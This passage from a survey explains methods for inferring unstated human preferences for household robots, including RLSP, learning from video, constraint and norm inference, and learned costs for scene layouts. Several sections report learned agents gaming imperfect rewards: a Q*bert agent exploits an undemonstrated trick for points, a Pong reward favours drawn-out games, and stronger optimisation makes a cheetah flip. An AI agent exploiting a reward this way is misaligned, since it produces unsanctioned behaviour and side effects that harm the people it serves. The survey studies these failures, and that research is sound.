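Reconstructing the past helps little on the running tasks because a snapshot of a running cheetah already specifies almost the whole task. The state includes speeds as well as positions, so a robot that tries to match the snapshot has to run.

History mattered more for two stranger skills: balancing on the front leg while moving slowly forward, and leaping. Another algorithm had discovered both without any reward. Only Deep RLSP and GAIL came anywhere near reproducing them. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell on its back. It needed 50 states to match the leap closely. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the balancing state is more informative because its slow-moving joints rule out the possibility that the cheetah is in the middle of a flip. They judged these skills by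 watching videos, after an attempt to measure the similarity was inconclusive.

The small worlds are more relevant to objections. There, Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had, while AverageFeatures let the toy train break and inferred that batteries should not be used up. AverageFeatures also failed to protect the vase, because it weights each feature in proportion to its value in the observed state. The vase feature counts broken vases, and there were none, so its weight was zero. Lindner and colleagues call this a quirk of the encoding and expect that counting whole vases would have fixed it. But most things people object to are absent when the robot arrives, so the problem could be common. Deep RLSP avoids it by comparing the room with simulated ones in which Alice broke the vase.

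The larger tests show that an algorithm can recover a skill from a few states, but none of them involved anything fragile, and Lindner and colleagues mention avoiding side effects only as something Deep RLSP could also do. In one failed experiment, they trained new policies for longer on the rewards learned for the two skills. The results got worse, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The learned reward was good enough to guide a weak optimiser but not a strong one. This is a reason for caution, because a robot that searches hard for the highest-scoring plan would be a strong optimiser.

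### Crumbs on the floor

In the psychology paper *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger asked people to do what RLSP does. They showed 40 American adults pictures of 23 small rooms, each a seven-by-seven grid with goals in three corners and up to three doors. In each room, somebody had dropped a small pile of cookie crumbs while walking across. The participants used sliders to show which door they thought the person had used and which goal they thought the person was heading for.

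The model they tested has the same form as RLSP's likelihood, a sum over possible pasts:

$$p(\text{crumbs} \mid \text{door}, \text{goal}) = \sum_{\text{paths}} p(\text{crumbs} \mid \text{path})\; p(\text{path} \mid \text{door}, \text{goal})$$

The model assumes that people walk efficiently to their goals and are equally likely to drop crumbs at any point along the way. The probability of crumbs on a given square is therefore 1/5 if the path through that square is five squares long and 1/20 if it is twenty, so the model favours short paths. Its predictions correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. A statistical model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner, reached 0.49, even though Lopez-Brau and colleagues had fitted it to the participants' answers.

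Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in these drawings closely matched the first group's answers (0.89), as expected if people answer by reconstructing what happened. A third group of 40 saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. The model did less well here (0.76), but still far better than surface features (0.19).

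These experiments measure whether people reason as the model does, not whether they are right, since nobody had really crossed the rooms. The task was also made much easier because participants knew that somebody had been there and had walked directly to one of the three corners. In a real house, an observer first has to notice that a person had anything to do with the scene.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report in a review that people begin in infancy to associate order with the presence of somebody who made it. This tendency can disappear or even reverse if gravity or another natural force could have produced the order. RLSP relies on known dynamics to make the same distinction.

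According to the same review, young children who see a picture of a dresser with some drawers open can infer whether somebody was searching or just playing, and how much that person knew about where to look. Other animals may find such inferences hard. *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) cites observations that vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for different predators, fail to infer from a python's tracks that a python is near, even when they have seen a python make such tracks.

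### Tracing pasts the way a renderer traces light

The crumb model was slow because it simulated people walking from a door to a goal and discarded every walk that missed the crumbs, which was most of them. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) put the number of simulated walks at over 300,000 for each possible goal, in a room with fewer than 49 squares and two doors. Their method gets comparable results from ten walks.

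Chandra and colleagues borrowed their method from computer graphics. To draw a realistic scene, a program must find the paths light takes from the lamps, off surfaces and into the camera. Most light never reaches the camera, so programs trace the paths backwards from the camera until they arrive at a lamp. Chandra and colleagues trace a person's path backwards in the same way, from the observed position (the camera), through the person's earlier steps (the reflections), to the unknown starting point (the lamp). Every path they trace passes through the observed position, so they never have to discard one for missing it.

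At each step backwards, the program is more likely to choose earlier positions from which a sensible person would have moved to the current one, and it adjusts the path's weight to correct for this bias. After each step it may stop at random. If the chance of stopping is one in ten, the program multiplies the weight of each path that continues by 10/9, which makes up on average for the paths that ended. Graphics programmers call this Russian roulette, and it makes a fixed *T* unnecessary. The method considers pasts of every length but gives very long ones little weight. It also drops RLSP's assumption that the snapshot comes at the end of what the person was doing.

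Chandra and colleagues compared their method with the older one on three tasks: the simple room, a room where locked doors stood between a person and a gem, and a table of letter blocks that somebody had abandoned halfway through spelling a word. They measured error on a scale from 0, where two sets of probabilities are identical, to 1, where they do not overlap. With ten samples each, the new method's error on the blocks was 0.36 and the old one's was 0.99. In the locked-door room, when the person was not yet holding a key, the errors were 0.11 and 0.41. Ten samples are therefore enough for a rough answer, but not always an exact one. The new method's conclusions also correlated strongly with those of the 200 human participants in each task.

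Another example, for which no human data were collected, involves a wish for something absent from the scene. A student lives near two parking spaces for food trucks, and a wall hides the farther one. A Korean truck is in the near space and a Lebanese truck is behind the wall. The snapshot shows the student by the wall, walking back towards the Korean truck. The program concludes that the student's favourite is probably Mexican food, because a student who preferred Korean food would not have gone to look, and one who preferred Lebanese food would not have turned back.

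Deep RLSP produces a single best reward, whereas this method assigns a probability to each possible goal, which would help with a problem like the far-away vase. But in the main experiments, the method infers only where a person is going, by checking every goal on a list. If someone steps around a vase on her way to a door, her goal is the door, and nothing on the list involves the vase. To infer objections, the method would also need hypotheses about what people avoid, which would make the list much longer.

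Few direct successors appeared in 2025 and 2026, and the closest recent work reconstructs events without inferring wishes. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) combines ordinary, ultraviolet and thermal images of a scene to infer what somebody did there shortly before, such as sitting on a chair, and to produce a picture of the scene at that time. *VeriScene* (2026) reconstructs alleged crimes from photographs of the aftermath and two or three witness statements, at least one of which is partly unreliable. When it cannot resolve a conflict in the evidence, it reports the contradiction instead of settling on one account. A household robot could use the same caution when the state of a room fits two very different stories about its owner.

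Both systems could supply the reconstructed past that an algorithm like RLSP needs. Lindner and colleagues found in 2021 that good inverse models were hard to train, and they expected progress in deep learning to help. Generative models are much better now, so training inverse models may no longer be the main obstacle, but there is little sign that anyone has repeated the experiment with current models.

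### A broom across a doorway

The crumbs and other evidence discussed so far were left by accident. People also arrange objects for others to interpret, which Lopez-Brau studied with Julian Jara-Ettinger. In one of their examples, a visitor looking for the way out of a building finds two doors side by side, one with a broom propped diagonally across it. The broom is easy to move, and someone who wanted to make the door impassable would have used something heavier, so the broom makes sense only as a message to use the other door.

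Their model has one person who places objects and another who arrives later and chooses a door. The visitor gives each option *a* the value

$$U(a) = R(a) - C(a) + \varphi\,\ell(a)$$

where *R* is what she gains from the option, *C* is the effort it takes, *ℓ* is how strongly she believes the other person wants her to choose it, and *φ* is how much she cares about that. Suppose she prefers the blocked door by three points, and each boulder in front of it costs her one point. If she takes the boulders for part of the landscape, *φ* has no effect and it takes four of them to turn her away. If she realises that somebody put them there, and *φ* is 10, a single boulder can be enough. It costs her only one point, but it convinces her that she should use the other door, which adds up to ten points to that option. Anyone who expects visitors to reason like this can save effort by placing only one.

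In the first experiment, 80 Americans looked at maps of farms on which a farmer had placed one to three boulders to keep hikers away from the pomegranates. Half the participants learned that the hikers would take the boulders for natural obstacles, and the other half learned that the hikers would know somebody had put them there. Participants judged how much the farmer expected hikers to want the fruit and, in the second group, how cooperative the farmer expected them to be. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.97. In the second group, a single boulder suggested that the farmer trusted hikers to cooperate, and extra boulders suggested that she did not. When Lopez-Brau removed the hikers' effort from the model, the correlation fell to 0.29.

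Other experiments used photographs of doors with objects that don't customarily serve as signs, such as a plant, a chair or a hat. The object stood either in the doorway, where a person could still get past, or beside it. Half of the 160 American participants saw each arrangement. Among those who saw the object in the doorway, 87.5% took it to mean that they should not go through, compared with 60% of those who saw it beside the door. The 60% figure is not reliably different from guessing.

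The result could have been peculiar to Americans, so the researchers repeated the test with 133 Tsimane' adults, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. The participants imagined visiting a friend's house and judged whether the owner wanted them to enter or stay away. When the object stood in the doorway, 85.7% said they should stay away, compared with 30.1% when it stood to the side.

People's interpretations of objects with an established meaning did not depend on position in this way. Among 60 Americans shown traffic cones, construction tape or rope-barrier posts, everyone who saw the object in the doorway said to avoid the door, as did 93.3% of those who saw it to the side. People can also learn new meanings quickly. In a final experiment with 160 people, participants first interpreted an object in a doorway and learned that their interpretation was correct, whatever it was. They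 then saw a door with only a picture of an object on it, which did not block the way. When the picture showed the same object, 67.5% said to avoid the door, compared with 43.8% when it showed a different one.

The American participants learned from the questions that somebody might be trying to tell them something, so the percentages do not show how often people would notice such a message unprompted. The model also assumes that the placement was deliberate. Lopez-Brau points out that a delivery bag outside a door is also a small obstacle, but nobody reads it as a request to stay out, because people know what delivery bags are for.

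A robot using RLSP or Deep RLSP would probably misread the broom. Both algorithms assume that the state of the world results from one person pursuing her own goals, a limitation that Lindner and colleagues acknowledge. Such a robot could infer that Alice put the broom across the door and that she likes it there. It would then step over the broom without moving it and go through the door. To understand the request, it would need to model Alice as someone who thinks about how others will interpret her broom. Even then, it would learn only about trouble that Alice had foreseen, which leaves out most unstated objections.

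## Learning from people in action: video, the order of frames, and what people avoid

A recording of Alice at the blocked door could show a robot things that the broom alone doesn't, such as who put it there and whether she sent a visitor round to the other entrance. Recordings also preserve events that leave no trace, like a spill that somebody mops up at once. A video that ends with the room as the robot finds it contains both the snapshot and its history, so a perfect reasoner would learn at least as much from the video as from the snapshot alone. Shah himself has guessed that IRL on large-scale recordings of people would outperform RLSP.

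In the room with four routes, footage of Alice's one crossing would add nothing if the robot knew where she started, because only one route leaves the vase intact. If it didn't know, the footage would show whether the vase had ever been in her way. A recording shows what actually happened, so the robot wouldn't have to sum over every possible past, as RLSP does.

Unfortunately, video lacks something that ordinary IRL needs.

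### Learning without seeing the actions

Ordinary IRL works from pairs of states and actions. For a robot, an action is a motor command, such as the torque at a joint, and videos of people don't contain motor commands. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that use only the sequence of states. These methods also allow the demonstrator and the learner to have different bodies. A slow robot cannot copy the actions of a fast one, but it may still be able to pass through the same states.

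Some methods recover the missing actions. The robot moves about by itself, records which action led from each state to the next, and trains an inverse dynamics model to predict the action from two successive states. (Deep RLSP uses the same name for a different model, which produces the earlier state.) The robot then uses this model to infer the demonstrator's actions and learns to copy them. One small mistake in copying can take the robot to a state the demonstrator never visited, where its next action is likely to be worse.

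Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, do without the actions altogether. They want the robot to have the same effect on the world as the demonstrator, whatever movements that takes. Their algorithm, GAIfO, trains a classifier *D* that looks at a change from state *s* to state *s′* and estimates the probability that the robot made it and not the demonstrator. The robot's policy *π* learns to make changes for which this estimate is low. With *π*ₑ as the demonstrator's policy, and leaving out a term for randomness, the objective is

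$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ln D(s,s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\big[\ln (1 - D(s,s'))\big]$$

In simulation, GAIfO performed about as well as methods that had access to the actions.

Suppose a change makes up 3% of the demonstrator's steps and 1% of the robot's. The best possible classifier gives it a value of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. A change that the demonstrator never makes gets a value of 1, the worst possible. Knocking over a vase and opening a window both get this value if nobody in the footage does either. A robot trained this way would avoid many objectionable states, but only because it avoids everything unfamiliar. It would also copy the demonstrator's bad habits, because it has no information about her goals.

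### Turning order into preference

To do better than the demonstrator, a robot needs some evidence of which behaviour is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, get this evidence from a ranking. Their algorithm, T-REX, takes a set of demonstrations ordered from worst to best, all of which may be poor. It trains a neural network to give each state a reward *r̂*, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. For two demonstrations *τ*ᵢ and *τ*ⱼ, the model's probability that *τ*ⱼ is the better one is

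$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and *β* equal to 1. The training loss is −ln *P*, summed over all pairs in which *τ*ⱼ ranks higher. If the better demonstration has a total of 5 and the worse one 3, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the network reverses these totals, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the rewards to reduce it. Ranking also removes an old problem with IRL. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits any single demonstration, but it cannot fit a ranking of one demonstration above another.

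Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. They used recordings of partly trained game-playing programs as demonstrations and hid the score from the reward network. In seven of the games, an agent trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration. In Breakout, for example, the best demonstration scored 32 and the agent averaged 221.

Those rankings came from the true scores. In another experiment with simulated walking robots, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations only by when a learning program had produced them, assuming that it improved with practice. In most cases the results were comparable to those with true rankings, so the order of events can sometimes replace a human judge. In a separate test with the one-legged hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs.

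Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, apply the same idea within a single video. They assume that a competent demonstrator gets steadily closer to the goal, so any later frame is better than any earlier one. The network gives each frame *s* a score *u*(*s*) and learns to make this probability high whenever frame *i* comes after frame *j*:

$$P(s_i \succ s_j) = \frac{e^{u(s_i)}}{e^{u(s_i)} + e^{u(s_j)}}$$

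A video of 100 frames contains 4,950 pairs of frames, each labeled automatically by which frame came first. The resulting score is a progress reward, which measures how far a task has advanced. With some additions to this reward, a real robot arm learned tasks such as opening a drawer and sweeping objects off a table. After training, the arm left nothing on the table, while an arm trained with the imitation method GAIL left 60% of the objects there.

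Rank2Reward learns which of two frames came later, but not by how much. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network to predict the distance as well. For frames *u* and *v* in a video of *T* frames, the target is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v - u}{T - 1}$$

In a video of eleven frames, the distance from the third frame to the fifth is 0.2, and the distance from the fifth back to the third is −0.2. Training on both directions matters because the reversed pairs serve as examples of things going wrong. The training also favours frames that are close together, so the network learns to detect small changes. After training, the robot's reward for each step is the predicted distance between its last two camera images, plus a bonus when it completes the task.

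With 100 videos for each of ten simulated tasks, robots trained on this reward reached almost perfect success on nine. On nine tasks, they also did better than robots trained on the task designers' handwritten rewards. Liu and colleagues suggest that the handwritten rewards give little guidance before the robot touches the object. In three tasks, neither twenty videos of people nor a single robot video was enough alone, but combining them worked much better.

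The training objective may matter less than the papers that introduce new ones suggest. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) compared six objectives by training the same network on the same data with each. The simplest objective, which pulls later frames towards a description of the task and pushes earlier frames away, performed best on average. Given pairs of states from random or clumsy attempts at unfamiliar tasks, the network trained with it picked the better state 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

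### Progress rewards from pretrained models

The reward models of 2026 start from vision-language models, which process images together with text and already contain much general knowledge. One model can therefore score many tasks, given a written instruction for each.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, keep the assumption that later frames are better. They picked eleven frames from each video in 24 datasets of robots and people, and labelled them in chronological order from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They then trained a model with eight billion parameters to predict these labels. Training reduced its average error on new frames from 0.38 to 0.30. That is still large, because a model that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of only 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels. The model is much better at comparing frames. On recordings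 of simulated robots, it put two states in the right order between 80% and 93% of the time, judged against the simulator's signals.

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model to compute rewards without further training. It gives the model the video so far and a statement that the video completes the instruction, then uses the log probability that the next word is "True" as the reward. On successful robot videos, the rank correlation between this reward and the order of the frames was 0.942, where 1 is perfect.

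Chen and colleagues warn that a high correlation of this kind doesn't prove much, because a model could achieve one by ignoring the instruction and scoring later frames higher. So they also paired the videos with the wrong instructions, and the average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a drop in probability from about 19% to under 1%. The reward therefore depends on the task, but it measures only whether the robot has followed the instruction.

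In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train a model to score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most robot datasets contain almost only successes, so they create failed examples from the successful ones. Sometimes they cut a video short, and sometimes they keep the video but change the instruction, so that a robot placing a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot. They then use a vision-language model to discard examples whose score doesn't fit.

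### When later is not better

In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that a single image does not show progress, because progress depends on what has already happened and whether somebody has since undone it. Labeling frames by elapsed time is a poor substitute in several ordinary situations. While a person waits for a kettle to boil, hundreds of nearly identical frames receive steadily rising labels. If she drops a spoon and goes back for it, those frames get higher labels than the ones before, even though she is further from finishing.

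Even a flawless demonstration can break the assumption. Liu and colleagues describe a person who reaches towards a drawer, puts something inside and withdraws her hand. Her hand looks the same on the way in, when four steps remain, as on the way out, when one remains. A network that sees single frames learns the average, 2.5 steps, which is wrong both times. They suggest giving the network several recent frames at once. In the comparison by Roy and colleagues, every objective failed on the door-opening task, where the robot has to reach the handle and then use it. When the model combined its three camera views, the best average correlation with the order of an expert's frames was only 0.14.

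A model trained only on labels from successful videos also rates attempts too highly, because it has no examples of failure. When Liu and colleagues removed the reversed pairs from training, the robot's performance dropped sharply on two tasks where it often failed to grasp the object, because the model counted the failed grasps as partial success. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues left out the manufactured failures, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale, although its training data still included some real failures from one type of robot.

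These corrections make a model better at recognising a failed task, but they do little to help it recognise side effects. In an invented example, a ten-frame clip shows someone laying a table. Between the sixth and seventh frames her elbow knocks over a glass, and the spilled water is still there when she puts down the last fork.

The clip contains 45 pairs of frames. In 24 of them, one frame comes from before the spill and the other from after it, and the frame with the spilt water is always the "better" one. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each of these 24 pairs raises the weight on spilt water. Even a thousand clean clips would not lower it, because frames without spilt water give no evidence about spilt water. Clean clips would teach the model that forks and plates explain the order, so the 24 pairs would raise the weight less, but they would still never lower it.

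Now suppose that she mops up the water after two frames. A wet frame follows a dry one in twelve pairs, and a dry frame follows a wet one in four, so the net push is still upwards. If the same accident had happened in the third and fourth frames, these counts would have been reversed and the push would have been downwards. The sign of the weight depends on when the accident happened in the clip, not on how much anybody minded.

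TimeRewarder's training target for the step in which the glass falls is 1/9, or 0.11, the same as for any other step. For the reversed step, in which the glass stands upright again, it is −0.11. RoboReward would probably give the clip a 5, because its scale measures only whether the final state meets the task's requirements, and "lay the table" doesn't mention water. Somebody could add "without spilling anything" to the instruction, but then people would again have to list their objections in advance. A pretrained model may well recognise a spill as unwelcome if asked, but none of these rewards includes that question.

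The person in the clip probably winced, swore or reached for a cloth. Such reactions are good evidence of an objection, and they appear in a recording but not in a snapshot. A progress reward discards this evidence because it uses only the order of the frames. The large-scale IRL that Shah had in mind would have to use more of what people do, including how they react when something goes wrong.

### What happens when a robot optimises the reward

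A reward that scores recorded videos sensibly can still fail once a robot starts searching for ways to increase it. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in a small maze, where they trained a ranking network on twenty demonstrations. The network also gave high scores to places that no demonstrator had visited, and moving towards ever higher scores did not necessarily lead to the goal. They corrected this by adding a classifier like the one in GAIfO:

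$$\hat r(s) = \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u(s)}} + \alpha \ln \frac{D(s)}{1 - D(s)}$$

Here *D* is the estimated probability that a state came from the demonstrator, the opposite of GAIfO's convention, and *α* sets how strongly the robot must keep to familiar states. The first term rewards progress. The second discourages unfamiliar states, so it would deter the robot from spilling water if no demonstrator ever did. But if the clip with the glass is among the demonstrations, a wet table is a familiar state, and the second term would deter spilling less.

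T-REX went wrong in a different way in Pong. None of the demonstrations won, and the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner or loser. The agent did slightly better than its demonstrators, by losing more narrowly. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score badly, yet the agent scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed and which happened to earn points. If an agent in a house found a strategy that nobody had demonstrated, nobody would have had the chance to object to it.

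Using the newer models, Wu and colleagues took a robot policy trained by imitation, trained it further in simulation on several progress rewards, and measured how often it then completed its tasks.

| Reward used for further training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 55.6% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Large Reward Models, progress score | 58.9% |
| Large Reward Models, three scores added together | 55.3% |
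| Robometer, another trained reward model | 57.4% |
| RoboReward | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

Two of the published reward models made the robot perform worse than before. Wu and colleagues were comparing their own method with its rivals, and they trained only one policy for each reward, so differences of two or three points mean little. They also requested a score every ten steps, but RoboReward was designed to judge finished attempts. When it judged finished attempts on a real robot arm, RoboReward raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person gave the rewards. On the harder task of moving a toy monkey onto a towel, it raised success from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with a person.

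Wu and colleagues also used progress scores to choose which of a real robot's own attempts it should learn from, keeping those with high scores and discarding those with low scores. With scores from the original vision-language model, before any training on progress, success at pulling a tissue from its box rose from 8% to 95%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%. With scores from their trained model, success improved on all four tasks. Presumably, an attempt that put the toy in the bowl but knocked a glass onto the floor would still score high, and the robot would learn to repeat it.

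None of these experiments measured damage along the way. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's terms, progress rewards are a way to learn the task part of what people want. Learning the frame part requires different evidence, such as what people consistently don't do.

### Inferring prohibitions from what people never do

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry assume that the observer already knows people's goals, and look for the rules people follow while pursuing them. They suspect that a state is forbidden when people with those goals would be expected to pass through it often but never do.

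The method begins with a model of someone who has no prohibitions and chooses a path *ξ* as Alice did in the four-route room, according to its total reward *R*(*ξ*). A prohibition *C* removes every path that enters the forbidden states and shares out their probability among the rest:

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z_C} \text{ if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

*Z*_C is the sum of the exponentials over all the paths that remain, and *Z* is the same sum without the prohibition. If an observer has seen *N* paths and none of them enters *C*, assuming the prohibition multiplies the likelihood of what the observer saw by

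$$\left(\frac{Z}{Z_C}\right)^{N} = \left(\frac{1}{1 - q_C}\right)^{N}$$

where *q*_C is the probability that a person without prohibitions would have entered *C* on any one trip. The more tempting the forbidden states, the more their avoidance counts.

Suppose Alice carries cups from the sink to the table. The direct route over a white rug takes 2 units of effort, a route along the wall takes 3, and a route past the window takes 4. With no prohibitions, she would cross the rug on 67% of her trips and pass the window on 9%. The robot watches her take the wall route five times in a row. Those five trips are about 240 times as likely if the rug is banned as if nothing is, but only 1.6 times as likely if the window route is banned, because she would rarely have gone that way anyway. A broom cupboard that lies on none of the routes has a *q* of zero, so the robot learns nothing about whether Alice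 would mind it going in there. RLSP could not learn about the far-away vase for the same reason.

The algorithm adds one prohibition at a time, choosing whichever raises the likelihood most. Banning anything that Alice could have done but never did raises the likelihood. For example, once the robot has accepted the ban on the rug, it gives the window route a higher probability than before, and banning that route too would make the five trips another 4.8 times as likely. If the algorithm never stopped, it would forbid everything except the exact path she took. Scobee and Sastry therefore stop it when a further prohibition would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. In one of their tests, the algorithm located an obstacle on the floor from the paths of people who walked around it.

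The factor of 240 depends on the robot knowing how much effort each route takes. If the rug is thick and awkward to cross with a tray, the direct route might take 4 units of effort. A ban on the rug would then make the five trips only 3.3 times as likely, and a robot that used the wrong effort figure would be far too confident that the rug is banned. Alice might also prefer the route along the wall because the radio is there. A reward for passing the radio and a ban on the rug can produce identical trips, and inferring rewards from behaviour is generally ambiguous in this way.

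A later paper, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Shehryar Malik, Usman Anwar and colleagues (2021), represents the prohibitions with a neural network, so the method no longer needs a small grid. They also found that an agent with a different body or goal could use the prohibitions learned from the first agent. This matters for household robots, because a rule against stepping on the rug should apply whether the robot is fetching cups or watering plants.

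Watching people pursue several goals is also the best protection against banning too much. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Konwoo Kim, Gokul Swamy and colleagues observe that demonstrations of a single task tend to produce a prohibition on everything the expert didn't do. With several tasks, the method can look for prohibitions that hold across all of them. If Alice walks past the window whenever she waters the plants, the window route cannot be forbidden. If she goes around the rug on her way to the table, the door and the bookcase, the radio is no longer a good explanation for her detour.

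David Lindner, who worked on Deep RLSP, wrote *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2024) with Xin Chen and other colleagues. Its method learns the limits people respect without needing to know their goals. It assumes that everyone respects the same limits and that each limit is a cap on some expected total, such as time spent near a cliff. If two people stay under the cap, so does anyone who behaves like the first on some days and like the second on others. The algorithm treats all such mixtures as safe and everything else as off limits. This guarantees safety if the demonstrators were safe, but with few demonstrators it leaves the robot very little freedom.

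### Rules that most people follow

In the basic version of constraint inference, a single violation is enough to rule out a constraint on a state. If Alice's nephew runs across the rug once and the robot treats him as another demonstrator, the robot will assign zero probability to a ban on crossing the rug. Social rules need a method that allows for violations, because a rule can still apply after people break it.

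In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan developed agents that learn norms by observing others. Each agent assumes that most others obey a shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires, but it has to infer what those norms are. It considers possible prohibitions and obligations, and updates its belief in each one as it sees others comply or not. In simulated communities, newcomers quickly learned existing norms this way, including rules for managing shared resources and for compensating those who did work that benefited everyone.

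A hypothetical example shows how an observer can still infer a norm when a few people violate it. Suppose that 90% of people would leave the last apple on a tree if a norm required it, and 40% would leave it without the norm. Of ten people who pass the tree, eight leave the apple and two take it. Each person who leaves it multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 2.25, and each person who takes it divides them by six. Together, the ten observations still favour the norm by about 18 to 1.

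This approach suits objections that people share. By watching strangers in the street, a robot could learn that people avoid walking through flower beds before it ever met its owner. It would not need to know each person's destination as precisely as Scobee and Sastry's method does. But it can learn only about temptations that people regularly face. A robot that can lift a piano, or rearrange furniture without getting tired, will have options that the people it watched never had to turn down.

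Compliance is also weaker evidence of what people want than of what the rule is. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that groups of agents could settle on common norms even when they began with different beliefs about them, because each agent inferred the norms from the others' behaviour and then followed them. This makes the norms stable, but it also means that a group could in principle keep obeying a rule that none of its members would have chosen, because each learned it by watching the others.

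## Learning from how scenes are arranged

A robot can also look for people's rules in how they arrange their things, without seeing anybody act. Homes are much more orderly than chance would make them, with plates in stacks, shoes in pairs and glasses upright. If people made this order because they care about it, a robot that learned the usual arrangement could treat any departure from it as something they would likely object to. It would not need to reconstruct the past or learn from the order of frames in a video.

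### Order as a sign that somebody cares

When Shah presented RLSP to other researchers online in 2019, he remarked that the world is surprisingly orderly, and that where there is such order, a person probably made it and cared about it. A commenter then proposed using order itself, or low entropy, as the cue. Entropy here measures how many detailed arrangements fit the same general description. Ten books by different authors can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders, and only one of them is alphabetical, so "alphabetical" has very low entropy and "in any order" has high entropy. Random changes nearly always turn rare arrangements into common ones, which is why a robot that bumps into things makes a room less orderly. The commenter's robot would consider how much disorder it might cause and how hard or expensive that would be to undo. It would walk around a glass vase, because broken glass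 is hard to put back together, but it might risk a cheap plastic one if the store room held an identical replacement.

When things are in order, it is often safe to infer that a person arranged them. If only one owner in a hundred alphabetises her books and the rest shelve them at random, the odds that an alphabetical shelf of ten books is deliberate are about 37,000 to 1. People begin to make this inference in infancy. The American Scholar's *On Expecting Things to Fall Apart* describes a study in which four-year-olds were more willing to believe that the wind had messed up a neat scene than that it had tidied an untidy one.

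One reply to the commenter pointed out that planets, ice crystals and anthills are orderly too. A robot can disregard these only if it knows that they form without human help, so it still needs the knowledge of dynamics that RLSP needs. Shah had warned that, without this knowledge, a robot that simply preserved whatever it saw most often would keep vases intact, because most vases are, but might also stop people from putting up warning signs near cliffs, because most cliffs have none.

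The commenter also conceded that entropy depends on who is looking. A desk may look messy to a visitor even though its owner knows where everything is. Nearly every arrangement of the papers fits the visitor's description, "messy desk", but very few fit the owner's, "I can find everything". A robot that stacked the papers neatly would therefore increase the disorder as she sees it. The same would happen if it rearranged books that she had shelved in the order she bought them.

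Even a correct measure of order would leave out how much people care. A replacement vase restores the order of the room, but it doesn't bring back the one Alice's grandmother gave her. Shah also replied that many things people want done increase entropy, as do many things they don't care about. A machine therefore needs to learn which kinds of order matter to people, and examples are the obvious place to start.

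### Learning a cost from example layouts

*SceneScore* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2023) shows how a program can learn a cost for arrangements from images alone, without labels or ratings. The program finds the objects in each image and records each one's position, orientation and size, and uses a pretrained image model to record its appearance. A neural network turns this information into a single number, the cost *E*. The network uses the objects' positions relative to each other, because a slipper belongs beside its partner wherever the pair is.

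Layouts with a low cost have a high probability. If *x* stands for the positions and angles of the objects and *s* for what the objects are,

$$p(x \mid s) = \frac{e^{-E(x \mid s)}}{Z(s)}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with a cost in place of a negative reward and whole layouts in place of choices. *Z*(*s*) adds up the top line over every possible layout of the same objects, which is too many to calculate. Kapelyukh and Johns therefore compare each real layout *x* with a limited number of counterexamples *x*ⱼ, and train the network to reduce the loss

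$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{-E(x \mid s)}}{e^{-E(x \mid s)} + \sum_j e^{-E(x_j \mid s)}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the network gives a real table setting a cost of 1 and three counterexamples costs of 2, 3 and 3. The fraction is then 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. If all four had the same cost, the fraction would be 0.25 and the loss 1.39. Training lowers the cost of the real setting and raises the costs of the counterexamples.

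Scattered objects would soon be too easy to tell from a laid table, so the program uses the network to make harder counterexamples. It scatters the objects at random, then repeatedly moves them in the direction that improves the network's score, with some random noise. This produces layouts that the network currently scores well. If they don't resemble the real ones, training worsens their score. After training, a robot can use the same procedure to find a good place for an object, or use the score to rank layouts it has never seen.

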